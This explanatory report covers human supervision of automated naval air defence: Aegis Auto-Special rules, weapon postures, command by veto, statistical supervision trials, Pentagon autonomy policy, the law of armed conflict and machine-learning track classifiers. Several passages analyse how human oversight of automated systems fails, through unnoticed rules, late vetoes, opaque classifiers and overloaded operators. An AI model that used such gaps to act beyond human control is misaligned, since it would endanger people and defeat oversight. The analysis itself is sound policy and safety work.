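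Captains also have a physical safeguard. After the *Saratoga* hit the *Muavenet* in 1992, the Navy introduced weapon postures, which *Weapon Systems Postures* describes as a way to prevent accidental firings. In posture 3, the most restrictive, the crew removes the firing devices and the captain keeps them. Returning to a readier posture can take several hours. Even in posture 1, the least restrictive, a crew cannot fire until an operator switches the weapon to a more warlike mode, according to the course's slide on battle groups. At the time, the US Fifth Fleet kept its air-defence weapons in posture 1 and its anti-submarine weapons in posture 2.

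A posture doesn't depend on anyone identifying a track correctly, so it prevents mistakes that a weapons control status can't. It also slows the ship's defence, so *Weapon Postures & ROE* says the captain is expected to raise readiness when necessary and keep the superior informed. The Navy had more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents in the years after it introduced postures, but the slides give no figure for earlier years, so they don't show whether postures helped.

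### Who approves a doctrine statement?

A doctrine statement can commit the ship to shooting at aircraft that nobody has seen yet, so approving it may matter more than approving a single shot. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, says that on Australia's Aegis destroyers one person programs the automation settings beforehand, and that the decisions involved require "command input".

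Unclassified sources don't specify whether an American captain must approve each statement, whether a second person checks what the operator typed, or how the next watch learns that a statement is active.

A crew could test a statement before activating it by running it against the previous day's recorded tracks. If the crew had lowered the minimum speed in the invented rule to 250 knots, the test would have shown that the rule matched every airliner that had taken off to the north-east and was still below 10,000 feet. The crew could also give each statement an expiry time, so that it lapses unless somebody decides to keep it.

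The table summarises who can change each control and how the people on watch find out.

| Control | Who can widen or narrow it | How the watch learns of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Governments and senior commanders | Written orders and the ship's summary of them |
| Weapons control status | Area air defence commander or a delegate | Voice radio and text chat |
| Weapon posture | Senior commanders; the captain can raise readiness | Orders aboard, and the state of the weapon itself |
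| Battle orders | The captain | Written orders, which the watch teams discuss |
| Doctrine statements | Operators, under the captain's authority | Not described in unclassified sources |

### Command by negation

Once the fight begins, the people who set these limits mostly listen, and object only when they must. This is called command by negation, or command by veto in Australia, and the *Gettysburg*'s group used it. According to the Australian article, it dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when radar and then guided weapons made battles too fast for any captain to stay informed and available around the clock. Captains began to let warfare officers make decisions while the captain was present or listening on a voice circuit, and intervened only to change or stop a decision, though the captain remains accountable.

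Captains decide how much authority to delegate. They can give an officer full authority over one kind of action and partial authority over another, and they may give less when they are away from the operations room. An officer might answer a foreign warship's radio challenge and inform the captain immediately afterwards. The article describes such delegation as a method for defensive and routine actions, where seconds matter. Captains never delegate the launch of a land-attack missile such as Tomahawk.

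A superior can veto an action only if they hear about it in time. The US joint manual on maritime operations, which the article quotes, tells subordinates to keep the commander informed throughout. But *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, another slide from the captains' course, notes that the Navy's guidance had changed from having captains keep superiors informed as they act to having them report the results, when it is too late for a veto. The slide is old and concerns taking the initiative in battle, so current practice may differ.

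Combining vetoes can also let a ship fire a missile without anyone having approved that shot. This can happen if the TAO may act unless the captain objects, and the TAO has activated Auto-Special. The captain's silence might mean agreement, or the captain might have been listening to the other voice circuit. The U.S. Navy's command doctrine defines control as "monitoring and influencing" action, so a silent captain is still exercising control, but only while paying attention.

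*JP 3-01* describes a stricter alternative, *centralised control*, in which a unit must ask permission to engage each track. Commanders normally use it against aircraft because it reduces the risk of hitting friendly forces. Centralised control is one form of the tighter control that Shukla thought the *Gettysburg*'s faults warranted.

### Handing over the watch and working with faults

When one headquarters takes over another's authority to identify or engage targets, *JP 3-01* calls for both headquarters and the units under them to acknowledge the transfer. The new headquarters should not take over until it can do the job. Watch teams hand over every few hours and could follow the same rule. *Own Ship Considerations*, a Navy training slide, suggests questions to ask, such as which battle orders are in effect and whether the close-in weapon system (CIWS) is in manual mode.

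An air-defence team also needs to pass on the weapons control status, the active doctrine statements, the mode of each weapon, the equipment faults and which friendly aircraft are in the air. With five-hour watches, a ship has 4.8 handovers a day, so its teams pass on 24 items a day. If they lose one item in a hundred, they will lose one about every four days, and later watches won't know it either unless somebody has written it down. The new watch on the *Gettysburg* lacked two of the five items, the equipment faults and the friendly aircraft.

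When a fault is reported, the team has to change how it interprets its displays. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, describes tests that check each combat function, from detection to assessing an engagement. The tests also help the crew judge how far the ship's readiness has degraded. If the tests reveal IFF faults, the TAO has to give less weight to a missing IFF reply.

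Instructors can train this by making the IFF fail halfway through an exercise without announcing it. A good team would notice that known friends had stopped replying, switch off any identification doctrine that relied on replies, and ask the carrier which aircraft were still flying. The captain can state in the battle orders how many faults an hour should trigger these steps. Teams should also practise with fewer people, because in wartime cruising, when no battle is imminent, only about a third of the full battle crew is on watch. This smaller team will probably face the first minute of a surprise attack.

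Ordinary drills may work against such training. The 1991 Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote tells sailors to train until their actions are "almost second nature". This saves seconds against a real missile. But if every fast, silent track in a drill turns out to be an enemy, the crew will learn to shoot at fast, silent tracks. Some drills therefore have to treat the usual reaction as a mistake. Kahn and colleagues also suggest that users may need to qualify again when their system changes.

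### Forceful backup

Training can also prepare sailors to challenge a superior's error. Investigators found this kind of forceful backup lacking in the *Gettysburg* case. On the *Vincennes*, an officer told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial. This was a weak challenge because it gave no evidence and Rogers could acknowledge it by raising his hand. A stronger one would have included a fact and a request, such as "Captain, it is climbing through 11,000 feet. Recommend we hold fire." If the captain did not answer the point, the officer would have to repeat it.

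Captains also have a duty not to punish mistaken challenges, because if they do, they will soon hear fewer correct ones. Instructors can test both sides in a simulator by secretly arranging for the captain to give a wrong order, then recording whether anyone objects and how quickly. A team with 59 seconds has time for a five-second exchange, but the same exchange takes nearly half of the 11 seconds that a fast missile allows.

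Extra people help most when they have different information. Suppose three people check a label, and each misses an error 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they share one faulty display, they may all miss it nearly 30% of the time.

Most teams probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the display misleads everyone in 25% of cases, and each person misses about 6.7% of the errors in the rest. Each person still misses 30% overall, and all three miss the same error about 25% of the time. Adding a fourth person at the same display would hardly change that rate, but adding one who calls the carrier instead, and independently misses 30% of errors, would cut it to about 7.5%.

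### Measuring supervision

A navy could measure how well a crew supervises by inserting false or mislabelled tracks into simulated exercises. For example, an instructor could add a friendly jet that is labelled hostile and gives no IFF reply, then record when somebody first examines the track, when anyone voices a doubt, what the TAO decides, and whether an operator halts the engagement while it can still be stopped.

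To prevent a wrong engagement, the crew has to notice the track, judge it correctly and stop the shot in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of success at these steps are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, each given success at the step before. The crew then stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about half, of wrong engagements. Scoring each step separately shows where training would help most. Raising the chance of a correct judgement from 0.7 to 0.8 would bring the total to 58%, slightly more than the 56% from raising the chance of stopping the shot in time from 0.9 to 1.

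Much of the equipment for such a trial probably exists. Aegis already recorded many button presses in 1988, but a trial would also need to record senior officers' console actions, which were missing from the *Vincennes* record. By the late 2010s the US Navy was using data replays and instructors' observations to debrief crews after advanced exercises.

The trials must include real attackers, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by vetoing every shot. The trials should be rare and unannounced, because a crew that expects a trick will check labels more carefully than it would on an ordinary watch. Instructors should use simulated weapons, to rule out another accidental strike like the one on the *Muavenet*.

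When trials are rare, a navy needs a long time to show that a crew is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a crew fails less than 5% of the time, it needs 59 trials without a failure. A crew that failed exactly 5% of the time would have about a 4.9% chance (0.95 to the power of 59) of passing all 59. If the crew fails once, the navy needs 93 trials in total. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure.

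At three trials per exercise, 59 trials would take 20 exercises, and by then many of the crew would have left. The navy could combine results from many ships, but that would measure its average crew and could hide a bad one. The trials would also have to vary, because 59 trials with silent jets would reveal little about how crews handle a false missile track. A review of the weapon before it enters service, which national policy may require, can't replace these trials because the crew doesn't exist yet.

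Bad crews are much easier to identify. A crew that stops only half of wrong engagements has about a 3% chance of getting through five trials without a failure, so five trials per ship would identify most crews that weak. This would add only modestly to a training programme.

### What the Pentagon publishes about Aegis

*Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation covering fiscal year 2024, describes three test events. In October 2023 the crew of USS *Carl M. Levin* faced targets simulating ballistic missiles and air threats, and also tracked a submarine. In December the crew of USS *Winston S. Churchill* tracked a surface ship and simulated missile attacks on it. In March 2024 USS *Jack H. Lucas*, which carries a newer version of Aegis and a new radar, took part in a test that used a simulated interceptor against a medium-range ballistic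 missile target. Problems with the radar and the weapon system kept the testers from collecting much of the data they wanted.

For both versions, DOT&E had too little data to judge *operational effectiveness*, *suitability* or resistance to cyberattack. Testing of the older version continued to show unreliable hardware and unstable software in the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis Display System. The display problem affects supervision most directly, because a crew can't correct a label on a frozen screen. But DOT&E doesn't say how often the displays failed or whether a failure ever misled anyone.

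The public report gives no measurements of human supervision, such as the number of mislabelled tracks that crews caught, the time taken to stop a wrong engagement, or a comparison of automatic modes. DOT&E puts its detailed findings in classified reports, which may cover some of this. Even if each of the three events had included one supervision trial and the crew had passed all three, the results would have shown with 95% confidence only that crews fail less than 63% of the time.

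The Navy can't fire enough real missiles to run 59 trials, but it could run them cheaply in a simulation with a crew at the consoles and some mislabelled tracks. It is building a simulation called the Combat System Test Bed to help assess the newer version of Aegis, and it expects to have it validated in fiscal year 2028. DOT&E doesn't mention a crew or mislabelled tracks in its description of the test bed.

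## What do military policy and international law require?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires realistic tests before an automated weapon enters service. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended and now has to give "sufficient confidence" that they will. The directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence, so it is unclear whether it would take 59 faultless trials per crew or only five.

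### What the directive asks of a ship

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version specifies what level is appropriate or who decides. The US government had already argued, in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. Flexible wording is reasonable when one crew has seven minutes and another has 11 seconds, but it gives an inspector little to check. A captain who activates a narrow Auto-Special rule for an hour and one who leaves a broad rule on all night could both claim to have exercised appropriate judgement.

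The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A ship in Auto-Special fits this definition if one wrong shot counts as acceptable damage, because the crew can switch the rule off before the next shot. If shooting down even one airliner is unacceptable, the crew must be able to stop the first missile, and they may have 9 seconds to do it. They would have almost no chance of stopping a Phalanx gun firing at a target six seconds away. The definition depends on what the design permits, so a ship can meet it even when nobody aboard is watching the right track.

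Under a US Defense Department directive, three senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Scharre notes that a weapon with any autonomous mode needs this review unless an exemption applies, and he names Aegis as a system with such modes. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and other crewed platforms against time-critical attacks, which leave little time to respond, or saturation attacks, which bring more weapons than the defenders can easily handle at once. The exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people.

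Aircraft count as equipment even when people are inside them. Scharre lists aircraft among the objects that such weapons may target, so the exemption can cover a system that fires at a fighter with two people aboard. The same system could hit an airliner by mistake. The category suits missiles, which carry nobody, but it gives no special protection to people in aircraft, such as those whom the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* endangered.

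Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements. They must complete engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. A doctrine statement with a boundary and an expiry time would serve this purpose well. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, "transparent feedback on system status", and a display that shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. A console that kept showing old IFF replies, as sailors on the *Gettysburg* described, would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for transparent feedback.

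Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules to ships. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Aegis went to sea 29 years before the first directive, so its original designers didn't work under these rules.

### Has the Pentagon replaced it?

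On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The order is part of The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for systems that are controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition fits a supervisor who can veto a shot better than one who must approve each shot.

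The 2023 directive seems to be the latest public version, since no replacement had appeared publicly by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have issued a newer one without publishing it.

People disagree about what an updated directive should fix. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. It is sensible to include recommendations because a crew may approve a shot at a wrongly labelled jet. He also questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. On a warship, the same launcher and missile can be in either category, depending on which doctrine statement the crew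 has activated.

The directive allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review for urgent military need. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records a law that covers notifying Congress of these waivers, as well as legal reviews. Ship defences already exempt from the senior review don't need a waiver, so the law may reveal little about them.

A government audit from October 2026 suggests that Pentagon teams follow such policies unevenly. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), auditors questioned officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage,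 and the principles come from a 2021 memo, not the directive. Still, the three answers about monitoring are worrying, because the *Gettysburg*'s IFF faults appeared long after Aegis had entered service.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how US forces choose targets but didn't announce it. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the public knows of it because Bloomberg News reviewed it and reported on it. It describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

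The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

The forecast already describes air defence at sea, where a ship in Auto-Special uses if-then rules from the 1980s to initiate engagements while people monitor it. The official's assurance is consistent with this only if such rules don't count as AI, or if the assurance concerns planned strikes and not self-defence. The doctrine matters more for planned strikes, where people usually have time to think. Automatic fire at a sea-skimming missile is justified because the crew has only seconds of warning, but that reason doesn't apply to a building that could be struck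 the next day.

### British and Dutch policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. A British destroyer can therefore run its Phalanx in automatic mode and still comply, if the crew has properly chosen when and in what surroundings to do so. The paper leaves the meaning of "context-appropriate" about as open as American policy leaves that of "appropriate".

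A committee of the House of Lords asked the British government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which weapons that statement rules out.

The Dutch navy has long used the Goalkeeper gun, so the Dutch government faced the same question. In 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, after people have decided to deploy it knowing that they can't stop the attack once it begins. The government adopted this definition. It seems to exclude Goalkeeper in automatic mode, because the crew can switch the gun off, and it would exclude Auto-Special for the same reason. Both are autonomous weapons under the American definition.

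The Dutch advisers looked for human control in what they called the *wider loop*, which includes the people who choose the weapon, the kind of target and the place. This approach is sensible when an attack lasts seconds, but their definition gives a lot of weight to an off switch that a crew may be unable to reach before the first burst.

### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The law of armed conflict binds every navy and changes slowly, unlike policies, which can change in 90 days. It covers a ship's defensive fire too. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Its detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land, but it also requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea and in the air. The United States hasn't joined the treaty,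 though it accepts the basic principles as customary law.

*Distinction* means attacking only military objectives, such as a missile flying at the ship, and not civilian objects, such as an airliner on its way to Dubai. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't break the rule. No court decided whether Captain Rogers's mistake was reasonable. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the judges ruled.

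Under Auto-Special, nobody has to judge the individual aircraft before the system prepares to fire. The captain's legal judgement therefore comes mostly when the crew activates the rule, and the question is what traffic the captain should have expected to match it. If the invented rule from earlier has a minimum speed of 250 knots and the ship is off a busy airport, the captain should have expected that an airliner might meet all four conditions.

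*Precautions* are steps that reduce this danger. Suppose 40 airliners a day leave that airport through the sector the rule covers. Each climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, so it spends five minutes below 10,000 feet. Airliners will therefore match the rule for at most 200 minutes a day, or 14% of the time. If the crew activates the rule only for the hour in which they expect an attack, about 1.7 departures are at risk instead of 40. The crew can also exempt any aircraft that answers a civil IFF query. If one transponder in a thousand fails, a rule with this exemption would match an airliner about once every 25 days, even if left on all day. However, an attacker could copy a civil code to qualify for the exemption.

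Crews also need to know where airliners are. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare that experts published in 1994, recommends that warship commanders receive continuous information on civil air routes, flight plans and identification codes. On the *Vincennes*, the identification supervisor checked a timetable, but the flight was running 27 minutes late. Live flight data would have been a better precaution if someone had had time to read it.

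*Proportionality* applies even when the target is a real missile. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Stopping a missile that could kill hundreds of sailors is a large advantage, so the law will usually permit the shot. The balance may change if a ferry lies just behind the missile in the gun's line of fire, since rounds that miss keep going. The law provides no formula for weighing sailors' lives against passengers' lives. Neither the invented rule nor the published criteria for Phalanx include a condition for a ferry, so a person has to make the comparison, either at that moment or earlier by restricting where the weapon may fire automatically.

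States that have joined the 1977 treaty must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Lawyers can examine Aegis and conclude that a crew could use it lawfully, but they can't review a doctrine statement that an operator will write at sea ten years later. None of these rules would have protected the jets in the *Gettysburg* incident, because distinction protects civilians from attack and doesn't govern mistakes about a navy's own pilots, so preventing those mistakes is a matter for military policy.

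### Three accounts of meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* spread after Article 36, a British campaigning group, adopted it in 2013. Most people in the debate like the phrase, but they disagree about where humans must exercise that control.

The strictest account requires a person to approve each attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wants someone to deliberate about the target before any attack begins. He rejects designs that give an operator only a limited time to veto, because he expects automation bias. Auto-Special fails this test. The standard is clear and prevents a captain from claiming that a decision made hours earlier covered an aircraft that has just arrived. Applied without exceptions, though, it would leave a ship defenceless against a missile six seconds away, and Sharkey has treated automatic defences against incoming munitions as a separate class.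 Requiring only approval is also too weak. People aboard the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* decided to fire, but in both cases they misunderstood the situation. Sharkey's demand for deliberation addresses this problem in principle, but few crews can deliberate in 11 seconds.

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thinks that looking for one person who decides an attack misdescribes how armed forces work. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she shows that a pilot may drop a guided bomb on an unseen target that others chose. Planners, lawyers, intelligence officers and commanders share control over the attack. On a ship, the equivalent group includes the engineers who set Phalanx's criteria, the commander who sets the weapons control status, the captain, the operator who types the rule and the watch that can stop it. On this view, Auto-Special can meet a requirement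 for human control if these people's decisions are consistent with one another.

Ekelhof's account describes navies well, but spreading control over many people is risky because each can assume that somebody else has checked. In her example of an air strike, people can study the actual target during planning, whereas the author of a doctrine statement knows only what kind of track will trigger it. Distributed control over a ship's defences is therefore weaker than in her example, unless someone keeps comparing the doctrine statement with the traffic around the ship.

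The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more exact test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or deploying it who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

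A correct result doesn't prove that a system meets the tracking condition. The invented rule spares the airliner only because it flies slower than 400 knots, whereas the captain wants to spare it because it carries civilians. If a tailwind took it to 410 knots, the ship would fire even though the captain's reason for sparing it hadn't changed. However, the condition applies to people and machines together, so it can still be met if an officer recognises the airliner and stops the shot. The tracing condition isn't met if the operator who typed the rule didn't understand it and the captain never learned that it was active.

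The table applies each account to two invented uses of Auto-Special and to the *Gettysburg*.

| Account | Narrow rule, on for an hour during a missile attack in open sea | Broad rule, still on near an airport after two changes of watch | The *Gettysburg*, where people chose to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Fails | Fails | Passes, unless approval must be well informed |
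| Control spread over design, orders and use | Passes if the crew understands the rule | Fails if nobody has checked it against the traffic | Fails, as known faults and flights went unshared |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably passes | Fails tracking, and perhaps tracing | Fails tracking, but the captain is answerable |

The account in the first row does not distinguish between a careful captain and a careless one, and it gives the most favourable result to the ship that shot down a friendly jet. The other two accounts are better guides for air defence, but they are much harder to enforce because an inspector would need the ship's rules, its fault log and a good idea of what the watch knew.

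### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. From 2023 a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement. The group had to settle these elements by consensus, without deciding whether they would be binding. A 2025 draft called for context-appropriate human judgement and control, with limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. It applied to weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, which appears to include a ship in Auto-Special. The wording may have changed by the time the group completed its work under that mandate in September 2026.

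The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do next. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, a report by the Singaporean news channel CNA. The proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference agreed instead that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews reports, but the conference didn't commit to that. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

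Supporters of a treaty argue that weapons are developing faster than diplomacy and that states won't keep voluntary promises. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed chance and pointed to a UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest, which would include most ship defences. Under its 2021 proposals, states would use the restricted weapons only against military objects and only where no civilians are present. A destroyer alone in the ocean could comply easily, but one escorting tankers past a busy airport might have to keep its longer-range missiles out of Auto-Special.

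Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result, and CNA reports that both want more freedom to develop such weapons. Both governments have instead argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. The United States has also argued that automation can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, and that a new ban could stop useful designs. Ship defence gives the claim about civilians some support, since an interceptor that stops a missile aimed at a tanker saves the tanker's civilian crew.

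Existing law forbids attacks on airliners, but it doesn't specify how long an automatic firing rule may stay active or how much of the sky it may cover. New limits on time and area would address this without requiring approval for every shot. Other navies would struggle to check compliance, because a ship looks the same from outside whether its missiles are in Auto-Special or waiting for an operator. Since the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, any one of them can block the limits.

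## Does supervision still work with machine learning, or with no crew aboard?

A time limit on an automatic firing rule helps only if somebody can predict what the rule will do while it is active. A watch officer can predict what a doctrine statement will do by reading its conditions. Navies are now adding aids trained on data, whose outputs are harder to predict. They are also putting weapons on vessels with no crew aboard, so the supervisor may be connected only by radio.

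### A rule and a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into categories, such as airliner, fighter and missile. Engineers train it on many recorded tracks whose identities they know. When it gets one wrong, a training program slightly adjusts the numbers, called *weights*, that the classifier uses to combine speed, height, radar echo and other inputs. There may be millions of weights, and an officer would learn almost nothing by reading them, because no single weight represents a rule such as "faster than 400 knots".

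A classifier may well outperform the invented rule. It can use a track's whole history, so it could learn that airliners climb steadily after take-off. But it learns little about situations that are rare in its training data. Suppose engineers test one on 10,000 recorded tracks, of which 9,900 come from the open sea and 100 are airliners leaving a coastal airport. It correctly labels 99.5% of the open-sea tracks but only half of the departing airliners. That is about 50 mistakes in each group, so its overall accuracy is 99%, a figure that would mislead a captain who relied on it off a busy coast.

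A written rule also has blind spots, but a crew can find many of them by reading the rule. Somebody has to test a classifier on tracks that expose its blind spots to find them. The difference is smaller on a real ship, where a crew may run many doctrine statements that act on one another's results, and few officers could predict all the combined effects.

A classifier could improve the accuracy of the crew's picture more than any of the other three conditions for effective supervision, but the crew will find it harder to tell when the picture is wrong. Sorting tracks automatically saves the crew time, but a label that comes without a reason takes longer to check. The crew can still stop a shot, but they can't easily correct what caused it. They can raise the minimum speed in a written rule, but they can't usefully edit a classifier's weights, so they have to switch the classifier off or write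 an ordinary rule that overrides it in one area. If they switch it off, they also lose its help with every other track.

Sailors may also be less willing to object to a machine-learning classifier than to a rule. An identification supervisor who distrusts a rule can tell the TAO which condition is wrong, but with a classifier the supervisor may have only a feeling, like Michael Riley's about the Silkworm, and a junior sailor may not mention it.

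### From Startle to learned updates in Aegis

In 2021 the Royal Navy tested two decision aids against live missiles during Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland and Norway. *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (Royal Navy, 2021) describes their use aboard the destroyer HMS *Dragon* and the frigate HMS *Lancaster*. Startle, from the British company Roke, monitored the air picture and gave operators alerts and recommendations. Sycoiea, from CGI, evaluated threats and advised on the best weapon for one ship or a whole force, as Scott (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes. Neither aid fired any weapons. The Royal Navy called them AI and machine learning applications but did not specify which parts were trained on data.

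Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of the *Lancaster* said he had identified missiles more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The Royal Navy claimed that Sycoiea made teams faster than even the most experienced operator. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* calls the trial an operational experiment and also claims faster engagements. Neither statement includes times, error rates or a comparison with crews who had no aid. The crews also knew that missiles were coming, so the trial could show little about how the aids handle an airliner or a friendly jet.

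Aegis has since changed further, if its manufacturer's account is accurate. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) describes machine learning that helps Aegis detect threats, separate them from false alarms and choose weapons. Specialists ashore use data from ships' missions to produce new model weights, which they send back to the ships. Lockheed Martin says this takes hours instead of weeks, and it wants to do the work aboard so that Aegis can adapt almost in real time. These functions identify threats and recommend weapons, but the company doesn't explain whether a doctrine statement can act on a label produced by machine learning. If it can, a ship in Auto-Special could fire because of that label.

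Lockheed Martin stresses that the updates build on the same certified software. That should reduce the risk of a software crash, but new weights can change how the system labels a track even if the program stays the same. If the old weights mislabel 50 tracks in 1,000 and the new ones mislabel 40, the update is an improvement, but it may have corrected 30 old mistakes and introduced 20 new ones. Half of the remaining 40 mistakes would then be new to every crew.

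The company says it automates its tests and draws on decades of performance data. This should catch many new mistakes, though old data is least useful for new kinds of drone. Independent testing is much slower. The Navy expects to finish testing the older version of Aegis in fiscal year 2027, after which DOT&E will issue a classified report. Strictly speaking, a navy that wanted 59 faultless supervision trials would have to start again after every update that changed how the system labels tracks.

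Some aids give reasons that people can check. Iris, from the American company Rebellion Defense, works on top of Aegis or the Ship Self-Defense System to spot tracks, predict their movements and assign weapons. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reported plans to test it on two warships in 2026. Ben FitzGerald, the company's chief executive, gave the example of an object that identifies itself as an airliner but is too small and very slow. An operator can verify the mismatch in seconds. The same check might reassure a crew about an aircraft like Iran Air 655, whose civil code and steady climb both fitted an airliner.

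In submarine hunting, people have more time but can also spread a mistake faster. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, describes a July 2026 trial of Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX program at Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational exercise near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped floating sonar sensors, and the program helped their crews identify the sounds the sensors picked up. When operators found a new sound, they labelled it, retrained the program and sent the update to the aircrew. Lockheed Martin estimates that retraining takes less than five minutes. If an operator labels a friendly submarine's noise as hostile, that mistake could reach aircrews almost as quickly.

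In October 2026 the US Navy gave Applied Intuition a production contract to equip five destroyers with another aid, the Intelligent Perception System, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*. The system combines cameras and infrared sensors to classify nearby vessels and warns the bridge of any on a dangerous course. It follows a prototype data-collection kit that gathered thousands of hours of recordings but ran no production AI aboard. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported that the Navy secretary presented the kit in February as a way to retrain models during operations.

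Less is public about other navies. Britain's Intelligent Ship project tested its programs in simulators. Peck reports that Chinese media described an AI for submarine hunting that combines sonar data with water temperature and salinity, but the claim is about research, not a system in service.

| Aid | Status | Who makes the main claims | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | Trial at sea, 2021 | Royal Navy | Alerts and recommends |
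| Sycoiea | Trial at sea, 2021 | Royal Navy | Identifies threats and recommends weapons |
| Learned weights in Aegis | In use by 2026 | Manufacturer | Identifies and recommends weapons |
| Iris | Ship tests planned for 2026 | Manufacturer | Identifies, predicts and recommends weapons |
| SensorMAX | Trial at sea, 2026 | Manufacturer | Identifies |
| Intelligent Perception System | Ordered for five ships, 2026 | Manufacturer | Identifies and alerts |

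### More time, or more to check?

Supporters expect these aids to leave people with fewer tracks to worry about. Brent Sadler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Defense One that such techniques could pick out a few suspicious vessels from 200. By the earlier queueing formula, an aid that safely removed half the tracks of an operator who is busy 50% of the time would cut the average wait from 20 seconds to about 7. Better labels would also help: in the earlier example of 200 tracks, cutting the wrong "hostile" labels from four to one would make about two-thirds of the "hostile" labels right, instead of a third.

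Critics fear that the aids will produce more output than anyone can check. If the same operator still has to check every track, and the aid adds one alert a minute that also takes 20 seconds to check, the operator is busy 83% of the time. The average wait rises to 100 seconds, longer than the slower sea-skimming missile takes to reach the ship from the horizon. An operator that far behind has to accept some alerts unchecked or ignore them.

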